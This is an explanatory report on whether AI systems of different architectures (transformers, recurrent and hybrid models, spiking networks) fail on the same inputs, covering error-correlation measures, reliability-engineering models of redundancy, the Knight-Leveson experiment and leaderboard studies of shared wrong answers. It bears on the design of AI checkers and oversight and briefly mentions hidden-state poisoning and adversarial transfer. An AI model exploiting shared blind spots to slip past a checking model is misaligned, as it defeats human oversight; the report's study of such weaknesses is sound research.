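# Shared failures across AI architectures: transformers, recurrent networks and neuromorphic hardware

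## How do the architectures differ, and what does it mean for two systems to fail together?

Two AI systems fail together when both are wrong on the same input. This matters because many safety designs use a second system to check the first, outvote it or take over from it, and the second system helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that variety in training data, architecture and provider is widely assumed to keep language models from being too alike, but that little large-scale evidence supports this.

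A neural network's architecture determines how it combines the parts of its input and what it carries from one step to the next. In a transformer, each position in a text can draw directly on all earlier ones. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the current industry standard. The main alternatives are recurrent networks, which process a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size; hybrid models, which alternate between the two methods; and spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, as nerve cells do. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips designed to run spiking networks directly.

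Systems with different architectures compute differently, but researchers have to measure whether they also fail on different inputs. Most large studies so far compare transformers with other transformers.

### How each architecture processes one short input

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, use a one-line program that shows well where the architectures part ways:

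`a,b,c = 1,2,3; a,c = c,a; assert a == 3`

The program assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to three variables, then swaps a and c. A model given everything up to the double equals sign should predict 3.

In a transformer, each token's position computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The position that must predict the answer compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation is called attention. One layer can fetch the fact that `a` took its value from `c`, and a later layer can fetch `c`'s starting value, 3. Attention works best when the answer is already in the text. In another of Li and Merrill's inputs, "John works for the National Hamburger Association of America. The National", the model only needs to find the earlier "National" and copy what followed.

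A transformer's memory use grows with the text because it keeps the keys and values of every token it has processed. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory for one standard attention layer at 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, against roughly 1 MiB for the recurrent layer used in its place. Many transformers use less memory by sharing keys and values among several attention heads or by limiting some layers to a window of recent tokens, which reduces the figure to 128 or 16 MiB.

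A recurrent network handles the same program from left to right. It holds a state, a fixed set of numbers, and each new token changes that state. After the first statement the state should encode which variable holds which value; the swap should exchange two of those entries; at the end the network reads the answer off the state and never returns to the text. In older recurrent networks each new state is a nonlinear function of the last one, which forces training to proceed one token at a time. State space models remove that obstacle by making the update linear in the state, so that a computer can process the whole text in parallel during training. In Mamba-2, one of the best-known state space models, the update that Lahoti and colleagues give is

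h(t) = α(t) · h(t−1) + γ(t) · B(t) · x(t)

where h is the state, x the current input, and α a number between 0 and 1. The old state shrinks by the factor α and the new input comes in on top. If α stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would fall to about 35% after ten further tokens and to half a percent after fifty. The model computes α afresh from each token, however, so training can teach it to hold the state nearly constant through filler and to let it fade when something new matters.

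A rule that only shrinks and adds cannot easily perform a swap. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on synthetic arithmetic tasks that require such tracking, while their Mamba-3, which lets the state rotate as well as shrink, solved them almost perfectly. The recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, a variant of a design named Gated DeltaNet, takes another way round. Its state is a matrix S that stores values under keys, and its update is

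S(t) = α(t) · S(t−1) · (I − 2β(t) · k(t)k(t)ᵀ) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

The last term writes a value v under a key k, and the bracket edits what the state already holds. When β is one half, the bracket erases the old entry under k. When β is close to 1, it becomes a reflection, and if k points along the difference between the keys for a and c, the reflection swaps their two values in one step, as the program requires. The factor 2 makes this possible, but according to Merrill and colleagues, the released models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 omit it from their versions of this layer. Two recurrent networks can therefore differ in what they can compute, and a result about Mamba-2 may not hold for Gated DeltaNet.

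Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers in one stack. Olmo Hybrid has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) note in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that seven in eight blocks are Mamba blocks in Jamba, a hybrid family with up to 398 billion parameters. Combining the layers helps with a longer version of the program, in which a list of bits comes first and the last statement looks up the bit at position a. The recurrent layers can track a through the swap, and the attention layers can then retrieve the right bit from the list. Merrill and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, neither a pure transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet can express this task in general.

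In a spiking network, units send each other pulses instead of continuous numbers. Each unit adds up its input over a series of short time steps and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The network encodes information in which units fire, how often and when. It can use attention or recurrence to relate the tokens of a text to one another. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of specialised chips, lists examples of both. Spikformer computes a form of attention on pulses, while SpikeGPT, which the survey calls the first fully spiking generative language model, builds on RWKV, a recurrent design. SpikeGPT would therefore handle the one-line program much as a recurrent network does, but with pulses as signals. Its versions have 46 million and 216 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

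Neuromorphic hardware is designed for this way of computing. An ordinary processor multiplies every input by its weight, even when the input is zero. A neuromorphic chip does work only where a pulse arrives, so a network with few pulses uses little energy. The survey cites a reported energy saving of roughly fivefold for SpikeGPT. The chip mainly changes the energy needed to compute the answer, which still comes from the weights.

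### What stays the same when the architecture changes

Changing a model's architecture leaves most of its development process unchanged. Developers train transformers and recurrent models on the same kinds of text, much of it from the web. They train both to assign a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and they adjust the weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In later training they often use the same human labels or example answers, and they choose between versions using the same benchmarks.

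Spiking networks fit this pattern more closely than their biological inspiration suggests. The chip survey describes two ways to make one. In conversion, engineers take a trained conventional network and replace its units with spiking ones, which approximate the original activations better when given more time steps. A good conversion will therefore reproduce the original network's mistakes as well as its skills. Engineers can also train the spiking network directly. A spike is an abrupt jump with no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so they substitute a smooth curve for it during training (a "surrogate gradient") and otherwise proceed as usual.

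Some researchers hold the shared parts constant to see what the architecture contributes. Le Mercier and colleagues compare Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B are more closely matched, because the Allen Institute for AI trained both with nearly the same tokenizer, data mixture and recipe. Olmo Hybrid still has 7.0 billion parameters to the transformer's 6.8 billion, and its developers changed the batch size in one stage of training and dropped the usual encoding of token positions in another.

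In this pair, the architecture has a small average effect on single predictions. Li and Merrill measured the probability that each model assigned to the true next token in ordinary prose. The hybrid's probability was about 4% higher on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 2.4% higher on function words, such as articles and prepositions. These are averages over all positions, so the two models may still differ widely on single tokens. The hybrid also retains a quarter of its attention layers, so a purely recurrent or spiking model might differ more from a transformer.

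### Architecture, model family and hardware

The word "architecture" causes much confusion in this field. Kim and colleagues, who compared the errors of 349 openly available models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, use it to mean the software class that loads a model's weights, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Llama and Qwen are both transformers, so a statement from that study that models "of different architectures" make similar errors is mostly about different lines of transformers. The list does include one state space model, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, and a second dataset of 71 models in the same paper includes three Jamba hybrids, but these are too few to support a general conclusion about attention and recurrence.

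The labels do not reliably show lineage either. DeepSeek trained its 67-billion-parameter chat model from scratch, but the model is labelled Llama. The name and exact size of SauerkrautLM-Phi-3-medium suggest that it is based on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, but it is labelled Mistral, while Microsoft's own model is labelled Phi-3.

For clarity, this section uses "model family" for models that share a developer, a base model or a lineage of weights, and "architecture" for the way a model computes. Two models can share one without sharing the other.

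| Pair | Way of computing | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | both transformers | each developer's own mixture | separate |
| Pythia-2.8b and Mamba-2.8b | transformer and state space model | the same | separate |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | transformer and hybrid | closely matched | separate |
| SpikingBrain-7B and the model behind it | spiking and conventional | a small addition to what the older model had learned | inherited |

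In the last pair, the spiking model can share most of its training with the model it is paired with, even though this looks like the most radical change of the four. SpikingBrain, a group of spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, is an example. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the report on its successor, describes how the first version was made by converting existing language models. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that the further training used less than 2% of the data that comparable models need. Pairing such a model with its source therefore doesn't guarantee a fresh view of the problem.

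Hardware is separate from architecture. The SpikingBrain models ran on a cluster of graphics processors from the Chinese manufacturer MetaX, so a spiking network does not necessarily run on a neuromorphic chip. Likewise, a transformer moved from one maker's processors to another's will give the same answers, including the wrong ones, apart from rounding differences. Running two copies of a model on different chips therefore protects against a defect in one chip, but not against errors that both copies learned.

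### Measures of shared failure

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 200 wrong, and 120 questions defeat both.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The failures of A and B are independent if knowing that A failed on a question does not change the probability that B failed on it. Independent models with these error rates would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, or 40. A and B are both wrong on 120, three times as many. B is wrong on 20% of all questions but on 60% of those that A gets wrong, so it catches fewer of A's mistakes than its overall error rate suggests.

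Let a and b be the two models' error rates, and let j be their joint error rate, the share of questions both get wrong. Let o be the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the expected value of o would be e = ab + (1−a)(1−b).

| Measure | Formula | Here | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | j | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Phi correlation of errors | (j − ab) / √(a(1−a) · b(1−b)) | 0.5 | 0 |
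| Cohen's kappa on errors | (o − e) / (1 − e) | 0.5 | 0 |

Designers ultimately care about the joint error rate, which is the share of cases that both models get wrong. But this rate depends on both how good the models are and how much their errors overlap. Phi separates the overlap from the models' individual error rates. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones that record whether each model was right or wrong, and here it is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

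Kappa also measures whether two systems fail together, but it is calculated from how often they agree. Statisticians devised it to compare human raters, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to measure whether two systems err on the same inputs, calling it "error consistency". In the example, the models are both right or both wrong on 84% of the questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 64% + 4% = 68%. The excess is 16 points out of a possible 32, so kappa is also 0.5. Phi and kappa are equal whenever the two error rates are equal. When the rates differ and the errors overlap more than chance predicts, kappa is smaller.

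Both measures reach 1 only when the two sets of errors are identical, which can mislead anyone who wants a backup. Suppose A is wrong on 200 questions and B on only 50, all of them among A's 200. A catches none of B's mistakes, yet phi is only 0.46 and kappa 0.35, both lower than in the first example. For a given model and checker, the checker's error rate on the model's failures is more informative.

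Phi can also be negative. If A and B each had 200 errors and never shared one, it would be −0.25. Independence is a convenient reference point, but a designer would prefer models that fail together less often than independence predicts.

Phi, kappa and the joint error rate don't distinguish between one wrong answer and another. The distinction matters for a safety design, because two models that choose different wrong options on a multiple-choice question at least alert the user to a disagreement. Kim and colleagues therefore use the agreement rate when both are wrong, which is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models choose the same wrong option. This rate should be compared with a chance baseline. On questions with k options, two models that picked at random among the wrong ones would agree at a rate of 1/(k − 1), or one third with four options. On the Hugging Face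 questions, most of which have ten options, the baseline is 0.127. If A and B chose the same wrong option on 90 of their 120 shared failures on four-option questions, the rate would be 0.75 against a baseline of 0.33.

That baseline is somewhat too low for real questions, because question writers make some wrong options tempting, and two competent models may choose the same one without sharing a defect. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong options alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of kappa that distinguishes different wrong answers and accounts for the probabilities the models assign to the answers.

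An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The transfer rate from A to B is the fraction of adversarial examples fooling A that also fool B. If an attacker finds 500 inputs that fool A, and 150 of them also fool B, the rate is 30%. This resembles B's error rate on A's ordinary failures, except that the inputs come from a deliberate search against A. The rate from A to B may differ from the rate from B to A. Interpreting the rate also requires B's error rate on the same inputs before they were altered, because if B already gets a fifth of them wrong, the transfer rate will be a fifth even if the alterations have no effect on B.

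Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to measure how much errors overlapped among sixteen standard image classifiers and among human volunteers. The classifiers were all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Both groups saw the same altered pictures: silhouettes, line drawings, and images with the texture of one object and the shape of another. The networks shared more errors with one another than the volunteers did, whatever their internal design. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, and its errors resembled those of an ordinary network without recurrence. The study covers only vision and includes no transformer, and recurrence there means several passes over one picture. It is still an early case in which a change in the way of computing had little effect on the pattern of errors. All the classifiers, however,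 had learned from the same photographs, the ImageNet collection. The researchers also caution that two systems using the same strategy must make similar errors, but similar errors do not prove that they share a strategy.

### Where the measures mislead

Two models agree more often as they become more accurate, even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 50% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. At 90% accuracy the figure is 82%, and at 99% it is 98%. The most common mistake is to report this raw agreement alone, without subtracting what would be expected by chance, as phi and kappa do.

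Kappa is noisier on small tests. Two of the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues used 160 pictures, and at that size two independent systems can easily produce a kappa of 0.15 or -0.15 by chance. With 1,000 questions the range shrinks to about 0.06 either side of zero, so the 0.5 in the worked example could not plausibly be due to chance. Geirhos and colleagues found that many publications use an incorrect formula for this range, and they calculated theirs by simulating 100,000 experiments with independent observers.

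Errors in the answer key do more damage, because a larger test does not remove them. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and two models answer those 20 correctly. The key marks both models wrong on all 20. If each model also errs independently on 5% of the other 980 questions, phi comes out at 0.28, where the true value is zero. If the models improve until each errs on only 1% of those 980, phi rises to 0.66. The distortion is largest for the best models because the faulty questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as real errors disappear. Faulty questions also inflate the rate at which models agree when both are marked wrong, since both give the same, correct answer to each one. Before concluding that errors grow more alike as models become more accurate, researchers have to rule this out, for instance by checking by hand the questions on which both models are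 marked wrong.

Even a correct measurement on a clean test applies only to the kind of input in the test. Suppose a phrase that makes both A and B fail occurs once in 100,000 requests. A test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 99% chance of not containing it, so phi could be exactly zero despite the shared weakness. The weakness would hardly matter in ordinary use, but someone who discovers the phrase can put it into every request and make both models fail every time. Conversely, models that fail on the same hard exam questions may respond quite differently to an attack that exploits the fixed state of a recurrent network, which a pure transformer does not have.

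## Why does redundancy depend on independent failures?

If two systems each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. Adding a second system that is no better than the first therefore makes a complete failure a hundred times rarer. This figure comes from multiplying the two error rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers working on aircraft, reactors and railway signals studied dependent failures, first in hardware and then in software. Their mathematics also applies to AI systems because it depends only on which inputs each system gets wrong.

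### Two systems with correlated errors

If systems A and B have the same error rate p and a joint error rate j, the phi correlation of their errors, written r from here on, simplifies to (j − p²) / [p(1 − p)]. Solving for j gives

j = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the first term is 1 in 10,000, the chance that both systems fail if their failures are independent. A correlation of r = 0.1 adds another 9.9 in 10,000, which makes joint failure about 11 times as likely. At r = 0.5 it is about 50 times as likely, and at r = 1 the second system adds no protection.

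Dividing j by p gives the probability that B fails on an input that A has already got wrong, which is p + r(1 − p). When failures are rare, this is close to r, however good the two systems are. The gap between the real joint error rate and the independent figure therefore widens as the systems improve. With r fixed at 0.1, it grows like this:

| Error rate of each system | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if r = 0.1 | Ratio |
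|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10.9 in 10,000 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100.9 in 1,000,000 | 100.9 |

In the last row, the second system still catches about 90% of the first system's failures, but a designer who assumed independence would expect it to catch 99.9%.

### Voting and common causes

With three systems, a designer can take a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three fail. If each system fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.01 this comes to 3 in 10,000, about 34 times lower than for one system alone.

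Reliability engineers often describe dependence through causes instead of correlations. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the components at once, such as a loss of power or a flaw in a shared design. The other failures strike each component separately. A two-out-of-three vote then fails either through the common cause or through separate failures in at least two components:

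P ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 10 failures in 10,000 and separate failures contribute 2.4, so the vote fails about four times as often as it would under independence. Adding more components reduces only the contribution from separate failures, so the system's failure probability never falls below βp, which here is a tenth of a single component's. For two components with rare failures, β and r are almost equal.

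Measured values of β are substantial. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 hardware study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, which had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a two-out-of-three system that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands. With realistic common causes, each must fail fewer than 5 times in 1,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.19 in the formula above.

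Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Testing may remove the faults peculiar to one component and leave the shared ones. Suppose that in the example with β = 0.1, engineers eliminate eight ninths of the separate failures and none of the common ones. Each component now fails on 0.2% of inputs instead of 1%, but β has risen to 0.5 and the vote fails only about a fifth less often. He found little hard evidence on whether this happens in practice.

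Pairwise correlations alone are not enough to predict how often a vote among three or more systems will fail. For three systems, if j is the probability that any given pair fails together and t the probability that all three fail, the vote fails with probability 3j − 2t, because adding up the three pairs counts every triple failure three times instead of once. With an error rate of p = 0.01 and a correlation of r = 0.1, j is 10.9 in 10,000. The vote then fails on 10.9 inputs in 10,000 if every shared failure involves all three systems, and on 32.7 if every shared failure involves exactly two. Measurements of pairs of AI models can therefore leave a threefold uncertainty about how often a vote among three of them would fail.

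### The effective number of models

When systems produce estimates instead of right or wrong answers, a designer can average them. Suppose N models each estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and each estimate has an error with variance σ² and correlation r with every other model's error. The variance of their sum consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

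σ² · [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

The average of M independent estimates would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of models:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98. For any positive r, M never exceeds 1/r, because Nr never exceeds 1 + (N − 1)r. The average of any number of models with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore never more precise than the average of two independent models.

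This formula describes the precision of an average, not the probability that all the models fail at once. Two models with r = 0.1 have an effective number of 1.82, which is almost two. But using 1.82 as an exponent would give a joint error rate of 0.01 to the power of 1.82, or 2.3 in 10,000, when the true rate is 10.9 in 10,000.

With more models, the formula becomes even less informative about joint failure. Take ten models with p = 0.01 and r of about 0.1, which gives an effective number of roughly 5. If the correlation comes from a common cause that disables all ten, they fail together about once in 1,000 inputs. Suppose instead that about 9% of inputs are hard, that each model fails separately on about 11% of these, and that no model fails on the rest. The error rates and pairwise correlations are practically the same, but all ten now fail together only about twice in 100 billion inputs.

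### Why separately developed systems fail on the same inputs

Copying a program gives no protection against its faults, because every copy contains them. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in the 1970s to address this problem. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes.

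Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfect separation between the teams is not enough to make their programs fail independently across all inputs. They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a given task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, their programs are like two random draws from this population, so their failures on any single input x are independent and both programs fail with probability θ(x)².

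In use, however, the system meets many inputs of varying difficulty, and the joint error rate is the average of θ² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

j = p² + Var(θ)

where p, the average of θ, is the error rate of a typical program. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In all other cases, separately developed programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

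Suppose two teams write programs without communicating, and each program has a failure probability of 0.001 on 90% of inputs and 0.091 on the other 10%. Each program fails on 1% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000. The actual figure is the average of the squared probabilities, 8.29 in 10,000, which is 8.3 times as high. When the first program fails, there is a 91% chance that the input came from the harder 10%, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1% to 8.3%. The correlation between their failures is only 0.07.

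Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware, which Hughes proposed in 1987, in which the operating environment replaces the input. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how variation in input difficulty affects majority voting. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would reduce failures by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it reduces them by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion would then take seventeen programs instead of five.

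Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, the probability of failure is 0.6 for a single program, 0.65 for a vote among three and 0.68 for a vote among five. As the number of voters grows, the system's error rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, seven versions were better than any larger number.

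The same limit applies to language models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each model's chance of error on a true-or-false question depends partly on a hidden difficulty shared by all the models. It proves that even the best way of combining infinitely many equally correlated models leaves some errors. If each model is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.5 (which is not the same quantity as r), the paper's formula gives a minimum error rate of 3.5%. The remaining errors occur on questions where the shared difficulty is high enough to mislead more than half of the models.

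### What a different design would have to achieve

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw from the same population of programs, so everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, with a separate difficulty function for each. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, the joint error rate becomes

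j = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two systems fail together less often than independent systems would.

Take the earlier example again, but let the second design find a different 10% of inputs hard. On 80% of inputs both designs fail with probability 0.001, and on the other 20% one of them has a failure probability of 0.091 and the other 0.001. The joint error rate is 0.19 in 10,000, about a fifth of the independent figure. Most real pairs would presumably lie somewhere between this case and complete overlap:

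| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail, per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| none | 0.19 |
| one tenth | 1.00 |
| half | 4.24 |
| all | 8.29 |

The break-even point is one tenth because 10% of all inputs are hard for B. If hardness for A and hardness for B are unrelated, 10% of the inputs that are hard for A will also be hard for B.

A second AI architecture would have to meet this standard. The population in the model could be all the networks that a given architecture and training procedure would produce from different random starting weights. Training another transformer in the same way draws again from that population, so the variance term remains in full. Switching to a recurrent or spiking network helps if it changes which inputs are hard. A new architecture that tends to fail on the same ambiguous questions and rare facts as the old one would leave the joint error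 rate close to that in the bottom row of the table, even if the two networks compute their answers in completely different ways.

Difficulty functions are hard to measure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for a single input would require many separately developed programs, which no ordinary software project can afford. Researchers can train dozens of copies of a small neural network, but not of the largest language models.

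These formulas also describe averages over all the pairs that a development process might produce, so a particular pair may be much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs from the same population may happen to fail on entirely separate sets of inputs. A designer with two finished systems therefore has to measure the overlap of their errors directly.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

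John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions (for instance, whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

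Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions only by e-mail. An earlier experiment with the same specification had already exposed many of its ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before entering the study, so that a shared set would not weed out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

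Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these.

To find out whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated how many shared failures independent programs would have. If program i fails with probability p(i), the probability that none of the 27 fails on an input is

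P0 = (1 − p(1)) · (1 − p(2)) · … · (1 − p(27))

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P1 = P0 · [p(1)/(1 − p(1)) + … + p(27)/(1 − p(27))]

The probability that two or more fail is what remains, Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1. With the measured error rates, it implies about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. The test statistic is the distance between the observed number K and the expected number, in standard deviations:

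z = (K − n · Pmore) / √(n · Pmore · (1 − Pmore))

where n is the number of inputs. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The observed value was 100.51.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in a million, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault occurred in programs from both universities, so shared classes cannot explain the result.

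Some of the causes were ordinary gaps in the programmers' knowledge. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. That mistake made the four programs fail together on only eight inputs. The same fault can produce different failures, depending on the rest of the program.

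Voting still improved reliability on average. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for three-program votes, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, three-program votes would have averaged about 0.000001, an improvement of over 600 times. Reliability also varied widely, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

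### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued, as quoted in Knight and Leveson's reply, that the experiment had not used proper N-version programming. They objected that students had written small programs as a class project, without a common development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

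Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They had deliberately kept the acceptance test short because it only checked that each program was fit for the study, and the students had already done their own testing. They also objected that the UCLA group's latest study had never tested for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code and found few, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs.

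The UCLA figures slightly support Littlewood's suspicion about β. Before acceptance, the researchers removed 82 faults from six programs, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, again including an identical pair. Five faults are far too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the share of common faults to rise if testing mainly removes faults that the programs don't share.

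Another objection was about the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors, because otherwise no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. According to their original paper, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control and switched the lights to red whenever the results differed. Disagreement is safe there, and only matching errors are dangerous. An aircraft in flight may have no such safe state, so Eckhardt and Lee count every case in which a majority of the programs fail, whether or not their outputs match.

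A second experiment is the best reply to the complaint about method. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had 20 programs written at four universities, using a development method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that these programs' failures were also not independent. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and again rejected independence.

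All these studies used small programs, and most used student programmers. Littlewood and colleagues describe one experiment with professional programmers working to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Two versions are too few for a statistical test of independence, but if the two had failed rarely and independently, the second would have masked nearly all of the first's failures.

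Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independent failures, not that the technique does not work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aviation demands.

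Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used different software versions in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used different processors.

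## Do different models make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs?

Language models from different developers make the same mistakes much more often than independent models would. When two of them miss the same four-option question, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random among the wrong options. The overlap seems to grow as models become more accurate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers. Only one recurrent model has separate figures, and it shared fewer errors with other developers' transformers than a transformer from its own family did.

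### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues mostly used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 2,041 openly available models. The researchers started with the 500 most accurate, dropped those without usable answers, and kept every remaining model from a major developer but at most five from any individual who had adapted someone else's model. This left 349 models, which form 60,726 pairs. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard supplied answers from 71 models made by 15 companies, including closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

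| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rate expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of a shared architecture label | +0.076 | not available |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 |

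HELM's agreement rate is higher partly because its questions have fewer answer options, which makes chance agreement more likely. The average pair of models is 34% of the way from chance to complete agreement on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM, so the two results are closer than they look.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which also reads images, and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B did so on 97% of the questions both missed, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, which both missed about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of their shared errors, and could not have predicted this from the suppliers'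 names.

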